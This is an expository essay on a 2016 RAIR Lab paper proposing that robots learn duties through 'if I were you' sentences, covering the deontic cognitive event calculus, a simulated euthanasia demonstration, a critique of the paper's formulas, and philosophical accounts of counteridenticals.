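# Deontic counteridenticals in the RAIR Lab's design of ethically correct agents

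## What is a deontic counteridentical, and why did the lab want machines to use one?

A deontic counteridentical is a conditional sentence that supposes one individual to be another and draws a conclusion about duty, such as "If I were Tom, I would have to apologise." "Deontic" means relating to what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In 2016 three researchers at the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab in Troy, New York, proposed that machines could use such sentences to learn their duties quickly by watching other agents that already behave well.

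Bringsjord, Ghosh and Payne-Joyce introduce the idea in *Deontic Counteridenticals and the Design of Ethically Correct Intelligent Agents* with two autonomous artificial intelligent agents, AAIA1 and AAIA2. AAIA1 earns praise for behaving well in some situation. AAIA2 observes this, later finds itself in the same situation, and reasons: "If I were AAIA1, I would be obligated to refrain from doing α." It concludes that it will not do α. Nobody has given AAIA2 a rule against α; the authors write that it has learned the prohibition by "somehow appropriating to itself" the ethical nature of AAIA1.

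That "somehow" needs explaining. AAIA2 is not AAIA1, so the "if" part of its sentence is false, and it doesn't necessarily have a duty that it would have under a false supposition. The conclusion needs a further premise, roughly that any duty the machine would have in the other's place is also one it has in its own. That premise is sometimes false. A passenger on a sinking ship may correctly think "if I were the captain, I would be obligated to stay aboard" and should still get into the lifeboat. The proposal therefore needs a test for when duties carry over, and the lab offers one in a simulated demonstration with three robots.

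The lab claims, with some caution, that its work is new in two ways. Philosophers had briefly discussed "if I were you" sentences, but apparently nobody had rigorously analysed the ethical ones or put them into a formal logic. The lab also hadn't used them to design a machine before.

The six-page paper, subtitled "First Steps", appeared in Bonnet, Harbers and colleagues (2016), *Ethics in the Design of Intelligent Agents*, the proceedings of a workshop held in The Hague on 30 August 2016 alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Selmer Bringsjord wrote it with Rikhiya Ghosh and James Payne-Joyce, whose surname also appears as Pane-Joyce. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who developed the underlying logic with Bringsjord, is not an author. Bonnet, Harbers and colleagues report in their *Preface* that they accepted nine of ten submissions, each after three or four reviews,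 so the workshop was not very selective. They also list Bringsjord as a member of the programme committee.

The RAIR Lab's publication list has no other title on counteridenticals between 2012 and 2022, but the list is incomplete (it lacks at least one 2017 paper on counterfactuals), so there may be another. The lab had come close to the subject before. Its page about moral reasoning in robots describes a robot that has captured an enemy soldier and reasons that, if it had hurt the prisoner, it would have acted against its own better judgment. The robot imagines having acted differently, but it doesn't imagine being someone else.

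### Counterfactuals and counteridenticals

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be so if something false were true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) give an everyday example in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*: "If John had gone to the doctor, John would not be sick now." People usually say this when John did not go. The material conditional, the "if…then" of elementary logic, handles such sentences badly because it is true whenever its "if" part is false. Since John did not go, it would make this sentence true, along with "If John had gone to the doctor, John would have turned into a goose." *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, another paper from the lab, makes the same objection, using a sentence about a police officer who would have thrived had a robot been more empathetic.

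A counteridentical is a counterfactual whose "if" part identifies two different individuals, as in "If I were you, I would take the earlier train." It is deontic when the "then" part concerns duty, as in "If I were you, I would owe Sam an apology." The duty may be implicit. "If you were Ruth, you would have phoned your father by now" contains no "ought", but it implies one when the speaker is holding Ruth up as the better child. The lab's researchers note that "if I were you" usually introduces plain advice, and they leave most such sentences aside.

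Their opening sentence fits the definition poorly. It tells the reader that if he were an assassin for the Cosa Nostra, he would be obligated to quit. This imagines him in a job rather than as a particular person. The example also differs from the robot one in where the ethics come from. AAIA2 is to borrow the ethics of an admirable agent, while the duty to quit comes from standards the speaker already holds, not from the assassin's ethics.

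### Deep and shallow

The definitions the lab cites differ on how much a counteridentical must suppose. The broadest, from a 2013 collection of the psychologist Paul Meehl's papers, requires only that the "if" clause falsify some property of a named or described individual. A lawyer's claim that the plaintiff would have escaped injury if the defendant had driven with ordinary care meets this definition, even though it doesn't suppose that anyone becomes someone else. R. A. Sharpe, writing in 1971, required one individual to turn into a numerically different one.

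Bringsjord and colleagues deal with this by dividing counteridenticals into deep and shallow ones. Deep counteridenticals put one agent in another's place, while shallow ones, such as the careful defendant example, only give an agent a role or surface property. The robot's "If I were AAIA1" is meant to be deep.

The division comes mostly from the philosopher John Pollock's *Subjunctive Reasoning* (1976). Pollock held that a true counteridentical must express the equivalence of the two individuals, not just an overlap in their incidental properties. He also sorted sentences of the form "if A were B" by whether the "then" part concerns A or B. For example, "if Ann were the Pope, Ann would live in Rome" applies a fact about the Pope to Ann, while "if Ann were the Pope, the Pope would be a chemist" applies a fact about Ann to the Pope. Pollock called the two types "simple subjunctive" and "preferred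 subject" conditionals. The lab finds his definitions too rigid and does not adopt the whole scheme. It keeps the contrast between casual reference to A's being B and cases where A *is* B, along with the observation that most shallow counteridenticals do not concern duty.

Meehl had raised the harder problem of which properties of the two individuals count. If AAIA2 were AAIA1, would it have AAIA1's body, its memories, its orders for the day? The lab took its answer from Fred Feldman's textbook *Introductory Ethics* (1978), which distinguishes five kinds of thinking that are called ethics or morality. The lab assigns one type of deep deontic counteridentical to each kind, and the type determines what A takes over from B. In the normative-ethics type, A takes over a worked-out ethical theory or principles drawn from one. A footnote mentions a second type, for what Feldman calls descriptive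 morals, the psychologist's study of how ordinary people think about right and wrong. In that type, A would take over B's untutored moral principles. For lack of space, the paper develops only the normative-ethics type, and it neither names nor describes the other three.

This only partly answers Meehl. It specifies that the ethics carries over, which is what a designer of well-behaved machines wants, but leaves open whether anything else does. That matters in the sinking ship case because the captain's duty depends on the captain's post as well as principles.

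Counteridenticals also matter in economics. To judge whether a policy helps Ann more than it hurts Bob, an economist needs a common measure of their welfare. One way to get it is to ask how a single person would rank being Ann in Ann's circumstances against being Bob in Bob's. That question presupposes claims of the form "if A were B, A would prefer what B prefers". Bringsjord and colleagues take this point from Matthew Adler's 2014 article on extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons. By their account, Adler judged counteridenticals too difficult to formalize and built a theory that avoids them. They describe their own attitude as "the exact opposite" and want a formal account that a machine can run.

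### The method the lab hoped to shorten

Since 2005 Bringsjord and a changing group of co-authors had worked on a different way of controlling robots. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello 2006) outlines it. Human overseers first choose an ethical code. The code may be utilitarian, Kantian, based on divine command, or a blend, for example with utilitarian rules for the dosage of painkillers and stricter duty-based rules for mercy killing. Someone then translates the code into a formal logic. Engineers add general truths about time and action, for instance that "later than" is transitive, and particular facts about the robot's surroundings, down to the floor plan of the hospital. The whole theory goes into a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs.

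The robot must take only permissible actions, with a proof of permissibility for every meaningful action. It must also perform all the actions that are obligatory for it, subject to ties and conflicts among them. Where the logic cannot settle a case, a human intervenes using an interactive reasoning system.

The main argument for such an elaborate logic was trust. The researchers had in mind a robot in an intensive care unit with the power to end a patient's life. Such a robot could pass every test and still make a disastrous choice in the next case. A proof rules that out, as long as its premises describe the ward correctly. The researchers added that moral philosophers state principles in sentences and argue from them, so a logic suits those principles better than a purely numerical encoding would.

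Somebody still has to write the premises, which in a hospital means classifying every relevant medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in each context. The task had grown by 2016, because Bringsjord had proposed an ethical hierarchy in 2015 that adds four categories to the usual three of forbidden, neutral and obligatory. Two of the new categories cover actions that go beyond duty, and the other two cover actions that are bad but not forbidden. The lab's existing calculus had an operator for obligation but none for these four categories. The new logic designed to represent them needed quantifiers such as "few" and "most", and the ability to generalize over formulas themselves.

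In their 2016 proposal, Bringsjord and colleagues still expect the older strategy to work "eventually", but they call it "rather laborious" and ask whether there is a faster route. They suggest that a machine could perhaps observe morally upright colleagues and use deontic counteridenticals to reason from what it sees to what it ought to do itself. They hope it could also learn in this way what is right but not obligatory.

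The new method could plausibly save labour on the second machine and those after it. The first ethical machine still has to get its ethics from somewhere, and if engineers build it by the proof-based method, they still have to do that work. The new method also gives up some of the earlier assurance. AAIA2 trusts AAIA1 because its past conduct was praised, and the 2006 paper found that kind of evidence too weak for an intensive care unit. The authors don't measure the effort that either method takes. They describe the new one as "intended to be much more efficient", and they acknowledge that it relies heavily on computational linguistics, because the robot in their demonstration receives the counteridenticals as English sentences.

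### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Both methods use the same kind of logic. The lab's version is the deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC, which the 2016 paper abbreviates as DeCEC to distinguish it from a "dynamic" calculus with the same initials. DCEC belongs to a family that Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced in 2008. Its core is the event calculus, a standard way of recording in logic which events happen when and which states of the world they begin or end. DCEC adds operators for what agents believe, know, want, intend and ought to do.

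The formula B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes at time t that φ. K, D and I work the same way for knowledge, desire and intention. Because φ can contain further operators, the calculus can express one robot's beliefs about another's beliefs.

These operators prevent a contradiction that can arise when a logician treats "knows" as an ordinary relation. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives an example. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that the killer is Moe. In fact, Moe owns the knife. Ordinary logic lets anyone replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" wherever it occurs, so it proves that the agent does know that Moe is the killer, which contradicts a premise even though all three premises are true. DCEC blocks the replacement inside the scope of belief and knowledge.

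The obligation operator O(a, t, φ, χ) means that, at time t, if φ holds then agent a ought to bring about χ. For a nurse robot, φ might be "the patient is in pain" and χ "the nurse gives the drug at nine o'clock". The operator includes the condition φ because simpler logics of duty, with only "it ought to be that χ", run into well-known contradictions. In the 2016 grammar, χ can only be the occurrence of an action. The two 2017 papers also allow a non-occurrence, which is the natural way to write a duty to refrain like the one in the AAIA1 example.

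A star marks an agent as it thinks of itself, so a* is what agent a means by "I". Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues use the star in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015) to describe the beliefs of a robot in front of a mirror. The robot can believe that the agent it sees has a red splotch on its head without believing "I have a red splotch". It forms the second belief only when it believes that the agent in the mirror is its own reflection.

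One rule of inference connects duty to conduct. Writing χ for an action of the agent's own, it runs:

From B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a*, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a*, t, χ)).

In words, if an agent believes that the condition holds, believes "under this condition I ought to do χ", and actually has that obligation, then it knows that it intends to do χ. The rule doesn't cover what the agent would be obligated to do if it were someone else, so AAIA2 can use the rule only after the duty it would have as AAIA1 has become its own.

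## How does the demonstration turn an "if you were" sentence into an action, and does its proof hold?

In the lab's demonstration, a test called match determines whether a robot takes over another agent's duty. A user tells a simulated robot, N3, what it would have done if it were another robot. One program checks whether the sentence is a deontic counteridentical. A theorem prover then looks for contradictions between the two robots' beliefs, and if it finds none, another program turns the "then" part of the sentence into movements. Unlike AAIA2 in the paper's opening example, N3 doesn't observe the other robots. It has only the user's word for what they would have done.

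### Recognising the sentence

Every deontic counteridentical is also a conditional, a counterfactual and a counteridentical, so the software that Bringsjord and colleagues describe checks for each in turn. It applies hand-written rules to the output of a dependency parser, a program that marks which words in a sentence depend on which others.

To find conditionals, the software looks for two clauses with a linking word from a fixed list, such as "if", "unless" or "provided". The parser gives "I do not know if I would like to go to the concert" the same structure as a conditional, although it is not one. To exclude such sentences, the software looks up the main verb in FrameNet, a database that groups words by the kind of situation they describe, and discards the sentence if that verb is about knowing or thinking. Other rules cover conditionals without "if", such as "Were you me, …" or a pair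 of sentences in which the first begins with "Imagine".

The test for counterfactuals relies mostly on tense. It counts a sentence as counterfactual if the "if" part is in the simple past and the "then" part uses "would", "could" or "might", or if the "if" part is in the past perfect and the "then" part uses "would have". This test also accepts some sentences that aren't counterfactual. "If Ann left at noon, she could be home by now" fits the pattern, although the speaker may well think that Ann did leave at noon. The software can also compare the sentence with known facts and count it as counterfactual if it conflicts with them.

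Counteridenticals are easier, because most contain the phrase "if A were B", which names two individuals. The software also accepts some sentences that name only one individual, if that individual does something the software's knowledge base lists as typical of somebody else. For example, "if you had painted the Mona Lisa" could count as supposing that you are Leonardo.

The paper calls the last step, deciding whether the sentence is deontic, difficult. A word such as "ought" in the "then" part settles it. Without one, the software needs information about whom the speaker admires. According to the printed rule, "if A were B" is deontic when the speaker finds A's conduct or properties more desirable than B's. This looks like a slip, since a speaker who holds B up as an example prefers B's conduct, and the paper's rule for "if I were you" puts the admired person second. The demonstration depends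 on the speaker's preference because its sentences contain "would have" and no word for duty. The paper then assumes that the sentences are deep and of the normative-ethics type, on the grounds that the knowledge base covers both robots' beliefs. It reports no accuracy figures for any part of the detection.

Language models have since taken over much of the work of turning sentences into logic, as Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had GPT-4o translate 103 short arguments, 47 of them bioethical, into a logic of duty. A theorem prover could verify the model's explanation in 77.67% of cases after at most three rounds of correction. The same model had more trouble with unstated duties in Park, Lee and Choi's *Deontological Keyword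 Bias* (2025). It classed as deontic only 6% of sentences from a dataset about duties when they lacked a word like "must", but 98% of everyday sentences after the researchers added one.

### The prover, the command module and the simulator

Talos is the lab's theorem prover for DCEC. It runs on top of SPASS, a general prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". In an example from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Learn How to Use SPASS!*, SPASS proves that Socrates is mortal, given that he is human and that all humans are mortal, by supposing that he isn't mortal and deriving a contradiction. This method suits the match test, which is itself a search for a contradiction. Users can choose which of DCEC's inference rules Talos applies, so that a proof finishes in reasonable time. The RAIR Lab's *TALOS* page describes the prover as fast on most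 proofs but its output as "bare bones at best", so a person who wants to know why two robots failed to match gets little help.

First-order logic has no operators for belief or duty, so a prover like SPASS needs a substitute. In their paper on double effect, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two usual solutions. One is to treat "believes" and "ought" as ordinary predicates, which is fast but can produce contradictions like the one about the owner of the knife. The other is to write out the whole proof system for these operators inside first-order logic, which is accurate but can be extremely slow. The 2016 paper doesn't specify which solution Talos uses. The choice matters for the match test because a spurious contradiction would look like a disagreement between two robots.

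If the robots match, the sentence goes to the commands-to-action module (CNM), which the lab was still developing in 2016. The module parses a command in English, finds actions with similar meanings that the robot can perform, and plans their order in space and time. For "given him medicine", the plan is to move near the pill, grab it, move to the patient and let go.

The robot carries out these movements in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulator with gravity, friction and fluids. A user fills a room with objects from a menu, and a separate program controls the robot over a network connection, so the ethical reasoning happens outside the simulator. In another RAIR Lab demonstration in PAGI World, a robot had one health pack for two injured soldiers. It first looked for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack, and would choose between the soldiers only if it found none. According to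 the RAIR Lab's *PAGI World* page, the lab no longer maintains the simulator.

### Three robots and three patients

The demonstration has three parallel scenes, each with one robot and one terminally ill patient. The patients, TSP1, TSP2 and TSP3 (for "terminally sick person"), all meet the usual conditions for voluntary euthanasia.

N1 believes it must never kill anyone, and it gives TSP1 a pill. N2 accepts voluntary euthanasia and believes it should support TSP2's wishes, and it administers a lethal dose. N3 believes we may treat our bodies as we please, provided the motive is self-preservation. It has no belief for or against killing someone else, so it waits for the user.

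The user first says, "If you were N2, you would have administered a lethal dose to TSP3." Talos compares the two robots' principles, and N3 does nothing. The user then says, "If you were N1, you would have given him medicine." This time Talos finds the principles compatible, and N3 gives TSP3 the medicine. The paper's explanation is that an agent ought to learn from those whose beliefs closely match its own.

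### The match test

For a sentence "if X were Y, then C", the authors write AC for the action that C implies. X and Y match if and only if no belief of X contradicts a belief of Y. In symbols, match(X, Y) is false when X believes some m, Y believes some n, and (m ∧ n) → ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The authors then formulate the counteridentical itself as a duty, for every time t:

O(X, t, match(X, Y), happens(action(X*, AC, t)))

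This means that if X and Y match, X ought to do AC. Once N3 believes that it matches N1 and that it has this conditional duty, the calculus's rule from duty to intention applies, and N3 knows that it intends to give the medicine.

The printed formulas have several problems that the paper does not discuss. One is in this rule, which has no premise about what Y would really do. Suppose the user says, "If you were N1, you would have administered a lethal dose." That is false, because N1 never kills. But N3 matches N1, so the rule still gives N3 a duty to administer the dose.

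The formal definition of match is also looser than the paper's informal account, which describes it as agreement on "something related to the action". The formula requires only an absence of contradiction, so two agents with nothing in common can pass. Passing also does not establish that an agent is a good one to follow.

### Why N2 fails the test

The authors take their conditions for euthanasia from an encyclopedia. An earlier version of the entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia*, has five of them. The patient has a terminal illness, is unlikely to benefit from a cure in the time left, and suffers intolerable pain or an unacceptably burdensome life. The patient must also have an enduring, voluntary and competent wish to die, and be unable to commit suicide without help. The lab's formulas 1 to 4 and 7 cover simplified versions of these. Formula 5 adds something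 else:

O(TSP, t1, candidateVE(TSP, t1) ∧ (4), happens(action(TSP*, consentToDie, t1)))

Under formula 5, if the patient is a candidate for voluntary euthanasia and has the lasting desire to die described in formula 4, the patient ought to consent to die. None of the encyclopedia's conditions contains such a duty. The paper explains the formula as meaning that the patient ought to consent in order to be eligible, but this is the "ought" of "you ought to register if you want to vote", which doesn't give anyone a duty to register. Formula 5 is also circular. By formula 8, the patient is a candidate only if he has already consented, so the duty to consent applies only to someone who has fulfilled it.

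The next formulas connect consent with death. Consent makes the patient a candidate, and a candidate whom the law deems fit for euthanasia will die. The authors leave out the legal proviso and arrive at formula 10:

happens(action(TSP, consentToDie), t1) → die(TSP, t2)

On the other side is N3's principle of self-preservation. The intended idea is that nobody can have a duty to do something that leads to their own death. Formula 11 expresses it as the claim that there is no condition m for which "if the action leads to the agent's death, the agent ought to do it under m" is true. The authors reduce this to formula 12, which covers every agent a, action x, condition m and pair of times ti and tf. With h short for "a does x at ti" and d for "a dies at tf", it runs:

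(h → d) ∧ ¬O(a, ti, m, h)

The reduction is valid, but it exposes a mistake in formula 11. Denying a whole conditional amounts to asserting its "if" part and denying its "then" part. Anyone who denies "if it rains, the picnic is off", read as a material conditional, is committed to rain and a picnic. Formula 12 therefore means that every action leads to its agent's death and that no action is ever obligatory, under any condition. It rules out N3's duty to give the medicine along with everything else. The authors presumably meant to deny only the "then" part:

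(h → d) → ¬O(a, ti, m, h)

In this repaired form, an action that leads to its agent's death is not obligatory, but other actions may be. The rest of the proof still holds. By formula 10, the patient's consent leads to the patient's death, so the patient has no duty to consent under any condition (formula 13). N2 believes formula 5 (repeated as formula 14), according to which the patient does have such a duty. The two beliefs contradict each other, so N2 and N3 do not match, and N3 receives no command.

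The repaired principle is still flawed because its arrow for "leads to" is a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Any action that does not happen therefore counts as fatal and cannot be a duty. Under the principle, a surgeon who misses an operation never had a duty to perform it. The conditional is also true whenever its "then" part is true, and formula 1 already has the patient dying of the illness at a later time, tF. Everything the patient does then counts as leading to death, so the patient has no duties. If N2 believed only that the dying man ought to pay back a loan, it would fail to match N3 for the same reason. The counterfactual operator that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published in 2017 might fix this, at least for actions that never happen.

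The result also depends entirely on formula 5. Without it, N2's printed beliefs cover only the patient's illness, pain, wishes and consent, and what the law allows, so they include no duty that N3's principle could contradict. N3 would then match N2, and the paper's rule would oblige N3 to give the lethal dose. Adding N2's belief that it should carry out the patient's wishes, which the paper mentions but never formalises, would not prevent this. On its intended reading, N3's principle concerns only actions that kill the agent who performs them, and the lethal dose kills the patient. N3 withholds the dose in the demonstration because it disagrees with N2 about the patient's duty to consent, and the proof never addresses whether N3 may kill him.

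### Why N1 passes

N1 believes that it must not kill. The authors write this as follows, for every condition m, victim x and time t:

¬O(N1, t, m, happens(action(N1*, kill(x), t)))

This means that N1 is never obliged to kill, which is much weaker than a prohibition. Nobody is obliged to eat ice cream, but eating it isn't forbidden. A prohibition needs the negation inside the obligation operator, so that N1 has a duty that the killing not happen: O(N1, t, m, ¬happens(action(N1*, kill(x)), t)). The 2016 grammar cannot express this.

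N1 matches N3 under either reading, since neither contradicts N3's repaired principle. The demonstration omits the more awkward comparison, between N1 and N2. N1's formula concerns only N1's own duties, while formula 5 concerns the patient's. As printed, the two formulas don't contradict each other, so the robot that never kills matches the robot that performs euthanasia. If the user told N1, "If you were N2, you would have given a lethal dose," the rule would oblige N1 to give one. Even a proper prohibition would not block the match, because it too would concern only N1's conduct.

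N1's success is also harder for the prover to establish than N2's failure. Talos can show that N2 and N3 disagree by finding one contradiction, but to show that N1 and N3 match, it has to establish that no contradiction exists. SPASS can end such a search with "Proof found" or "Completion found", which means there is no proof. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics warns that the search may also run forever, because no procedure can decide the validity of every first-order formula.

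Bringsjord and colleagues don't specify what N3 should do if Talos runs out of time. If a timeout counts as a match, N3 may take on a duty from a robot whose principles contradict its own. If it counts as a mismatch, N3 does nothing, which is safer if the dose could be lethal but could leave a patient without medicine. Even a completed search can be wrong, because Talos uses only the inference rules that the user switched on. With fewer rules it finishes sooner, but it may report a match after missing a contradiction that the full calculus would find.

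## Can the lab's logic express what "if I were you" means?

Bringsjord and colleagues formalize a deontic counteridentical without an identity statement or a counterfactual connective. Where the English has "if X were Y", their formula has match(X, Y), which is true when the two agents' beliefs don't contradict each other. N3 can match N1 without anyone supposing that N3 is N1. A year later Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published a counterfactual connective for the same family of logics, so a designer could now try to formalize the English sentence directly, with n3 = n1 as its "if" part. Philosophers and linguists have found such sentences unusually hard to interpret.

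### An "if" part that could not be true

The standard account of counterfactuals, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, uses possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. "If John had gone to the doctor, he would be well" is true if, of the worlds where he went, John is well in those most like ours. When the "if" part holds in no possible world, there is no world where it holds and the "then" part fails, so the account makes the counterfactual true whatever its "then" part is.

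Saul Kripke argued that a name picks out the same individual in every possible world. If so, "N1" and "N3", which name two different robots here, don't name the same robot in any possible world, and N3 could not have been N1. If counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are automatically true, then "If N3 were N1, it would give the medicine" is true, but so is "If N3 were N1, it would give a lethal dose." Speakers don't treat such sentences as automatically true. Deigan (2017), in *Counterfactual Double Lives*, gives the example "If I were Shaq I'd be 200 ft tall", which seems plainly false.

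### Evidence from three pairs of sentences

In *Counteridenticals*, the philosopher Alex Kocurek collects evidence about how people understand these sentences. Much of it suggests that the "were" in "if I were you" doesn't express identity.

The warning "If I were you, I would not push that button" becomes odd if "were you" is replaced with "were identical to you," because the new sentence supposes that speaker and listener are a single person. Yet "is" and "is identical to" seem to mean the same in plain statements such as "Cicero is Tully."

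In another pair, reversing the terms changes the meaning, even though identity is symmetric (if Cicero is Tully, then Tully is Cicero). "If I were you, I would bet on that horse" differs from "If you were me, I would bet on that horse." Kocurek imagines a case for the second sentence in which Alpha, an expert rider, is about to race against Beta, a novice with a superb horse called Carrot. Beta tells Alpha to bet on Carrot, and Alpha replies, "If you were me, I would." Alpha means that Carrot would be worth betting on with a better rider.

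The remaining pair differs in one pronoun. Alice, who is running for mayor, is talking to Beth. If Alice says "If I were you, I would vote for me", she is asking for Beth's vote. If she says "If I were you, I would vote for myself", she is advising Beth to vote for herself. But both pronouns should refer to Alice, and if Alice and Beth were one person, they would be a single candidate.

Deigan independently noticed the same puzzle in sentences whose "if" part is clearly possible. "If I were a police officer, I would arrest me" makes sense, and the speaker could have joined the police. The speaker appears twice in the imagined scene, as the officer and as the culprit. But if "I" and "me" both refer to the actual speaker in every possible world, the officer and the culprit must be the same person, which is not what the sentence means.

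### Four explanations

Perhaps people don't mean these sentences literally. "If you lose, you lose" is also trivially true, and listeners hear it as advice to stop worrying. Kocurek answers that this sort of extra meaning disappears when a speaker expresses doubt. "I doubt that if you lose, you lose" sounds absurd, but "I doubt that if I were you, I would bet on that horse" is fine. Metaphor is a better candidate, since "Juliet is the sun" also changes its sense when reversed and loses its metaphorical sense when "is" is replaced with "is identical to". However, sentences about real mistakes, which involve no metaphor, show the same oddities. Suppose that at a masked ball Katherine wears Rosaline's mask and Rosaline wears Maria's. Biron, who doesn't know about the exchange, believes that Katherine is Rosaline, but he doesn't believe that Rosaline is Katherine.

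A second proposal is that "you" in "if I were you" stands for a property, such as being in your position. Names and pronouns can work like this, as in "You are no Mother Teresa." The proposal explains all three pairs, because a person can have one of your properties without being you, and there are still two people in the scene. Kocurek considers it a good fallback but has several objections:

- Position alone is too narrow. If Earth were Jupiter, it would be hundreds of times bigger, but it might not be if it were only in Jupiter's position.
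- English speakers can string properties together, as in "if he were smart, kind and brave", but they can't say "if I were rich, clever and you".
- "If Alyssa is Einstein, she aced the test" sounds wrong because everyone knows that Alyssa isn't Einstein. If "is Einstein" only meant "is a famous physicist", it should sound fine to someone who doesn't know what Alyssa does.

The linguist Carina Kauf defends a more flexible version in *Counteridenticals and dream reports*. In her version, the verb "be" converts the second individual into those of their properties that matter in the context, and an imagined version of the first individual has these properties. Suppose Ann likes a blue dress that she can't afford, while Ruth can afford it but prefers a red one. Ann can still truly tell Ruth, "If I were you, I'd buy the blue dress." The imagined buyer has Ann's taste and Ruth's money, although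 neither woman would buy the dress herself. Because the verb does the converting, "you" still refers to a person, and Kauf's version seems to avoid the objection about "rich, clever and you".

Other philosophers keep Kripke's view of identity but add impossible worlds. Conditionals unrelated to identity also give them reason to do so. For example, standard arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, yet "if it could, logicians would be surprised" seems informative rather than trivially true. With impossible worlds, conditionals that begin "if N3 were N1" are no longer all true. Kocurek objects that the theory still cannot express the difference between "were you" and "were identical to you", or between "vote for me" and "vote for myself".

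The theory also has trouble whether or not the laws of logic hold under an impossible supposition. If they hold, "If I were you and you were me, I would hate you" should imply that I would hate myself, which it plainly doesn't. If they fail, the theory can accommodate this evidence, but it could accommodate almost any other evidence too.

Kocurek's own solution is to give up the necessity of identity, following a paragraph in Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). Lewis held that each individual exists in only one world. On his view, Alice could have been tall because some other world contains a tall counterpart of her, meaning whoever there resembles her most. People can resemble each other in different respects, so who counts as Alice's counterpart depends on which respect matters. For "if I were you", Lewis looked to worlds where the speaker and the listener share a counterpart, who is "in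 your predicament with my ideas".

Kocurek marks the respect of resemblance with a number on each term. With > for the counterfactual, Alice's two sentences become:

"I would vote for me": (I¹ = you²) > VoteFor(I¹, I³)

"I would vote for myself": (I¹ = you²) > VoteFor(I¹, I¹)

Here 1 stands for resemblance in preferences, 2 for resemblance as a voter and 3 for resemblance as a candidate. In the "me" sentence, someone with Alice's preferences and Beth's vote chooses the candidate who corresponds to Alice. In the "myself" sentence, that voter chooses herself. "Identical to" requires the same number on both sides, which distinguishes the two sentences about the button. Swapping "I" and "you" changes which numbers recur later in the sentence.

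Kocurek makes the one repair Lewis's version needed by evaluating a sentence at a world together with an assignment of counterparts to names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", for example, are both names for Venus. In a world where Venus has two counterparts, Lewis's truth conditions don't determine which of them is Hesperus, so anything that would be true of Hesperus would also be true of Phosphorus.

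The main problem with Kocurek's view is that it implies Aristotle might not have been Aristotle, which many philosophers will reject. Kocurek replies that Aristotle is still necessarily identical to himself, but that being Aristotle means filling a certain role, which he might not have filled. A more practical difficulty is choosing the numbers. Kocurek suggests adding phrases such as "with my beliefs" or "as a bettor" to each term and giving different phrases different numbers, but concedes that the method isn't fully precise. Deigan, who also favours counterpart theory, warns that its flexibility may allow readings that the sentences don't have.

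### The lab's counterfactual rule

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds. They cite proofs that some conceptions of possible worlds are inconsistent, and they prefer to define the operators of their logic by what an agent can prove. They also note that theories based on possible worlds have trouble with "or" in the if-clause. "If Ann had rested or taken medicine, she would be well" should imply both that she would be well if she had rested and that she would be well if she had taken medicine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own rule guarantees only one of the two, unless the known facts leave open both that she rested and that she took medicine. In a counterfactual, the known facts usually rule out both.

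The rule starts from a set of facts, Γ. Writing φ ↪ ψ for "if φ were so, ψ would be so", it allows a proof of φ ↪ ψ from Γ in exactly two cases:

- φ is inconsistent by itself; or
- some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ.

The reasoner discards enough facts to make the rest consistent with the supposition, then works out what follows. In the paper's example, Γ contains "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". To suppose that Socrates isn't mortal, the reasoner can discard the fact that he is human. It can then use the remaining generalisation to prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human. With a material conditional, the same false supposition would lead to any conclusion, including a contradiction.

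The lab tested the rule on 16 problems with between 2 and 15 premises. Its prover took an average of 2.5 seconds to prove the counterfactual it was supposed to prove, and 0.17 seconds to prove a material conditional with an absurd conclusion. It spent an average of 19.7 seconds, and up to two minutes, on counterfactuals with absurd conclusions, mainly because it reached its time limit. The search can be slow because the program may have to try every subset of Γ, and 15 premises have 32,768 subsets. The program counts a set of formulas as consistent if it finds no contradiction in the time allowed.

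The lab also used the rule to complete its formal version of the doctrine of double effect, a principle about actions with both good and bad effects. This version requires an agent to believe that it would not perform the action if it were in a different situation, and deriving this took about 8.4 seconds. The agent doesn't have to imagine being another agent, only being in another situation.

These results suggest that the rule is practical for small problems. They don't show that it agrees with human judgment, because the "true" counterfactuals in the test are the ones the theory itself allows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave validation by people to future work. Even the Socrates example raises a doubt, because if the reasoner discards "all humans are mortal" and keeps "Socrates is human", it can prove that Socrates would still be human if he were not mortal, the opposite of the paper's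 conclusion.

### What happens if N3 is N1

The same thing happens with a counteridentical, as an example that is not from the lab's papers shows. Suppose that N1 gives a patient medicine and N3 doesn't. Γ contains three facts:

n3 ≠ n1

Gives(n1)

¬Gives(n3)

The supposition is n3 = n1. It is consistent by itself, because in ordinary first-order logic two names can refer to the same thing. To make room for it, the reasoner has to discard n3 ≠ n1 and one of the other facts. If it keeps Gives(n1), it can substitute one name for the other and prove:

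(n3 = n1) ↪ Gives(n3)

If it keeps ¬Gives(n3) instead, it can prove:

(n3 = n1) ↪ ¬Gives(n3)

So N3 would give the medicine if it were N1, and N3 would not give the medicine if it were N1. The logic remains consistent, since a contradiction would follow only if N3 really were N1. But N3 can't use these results to decide what to do. The same problem arises if "gives the medicine" is replaced with "has a duty to give the medicine".

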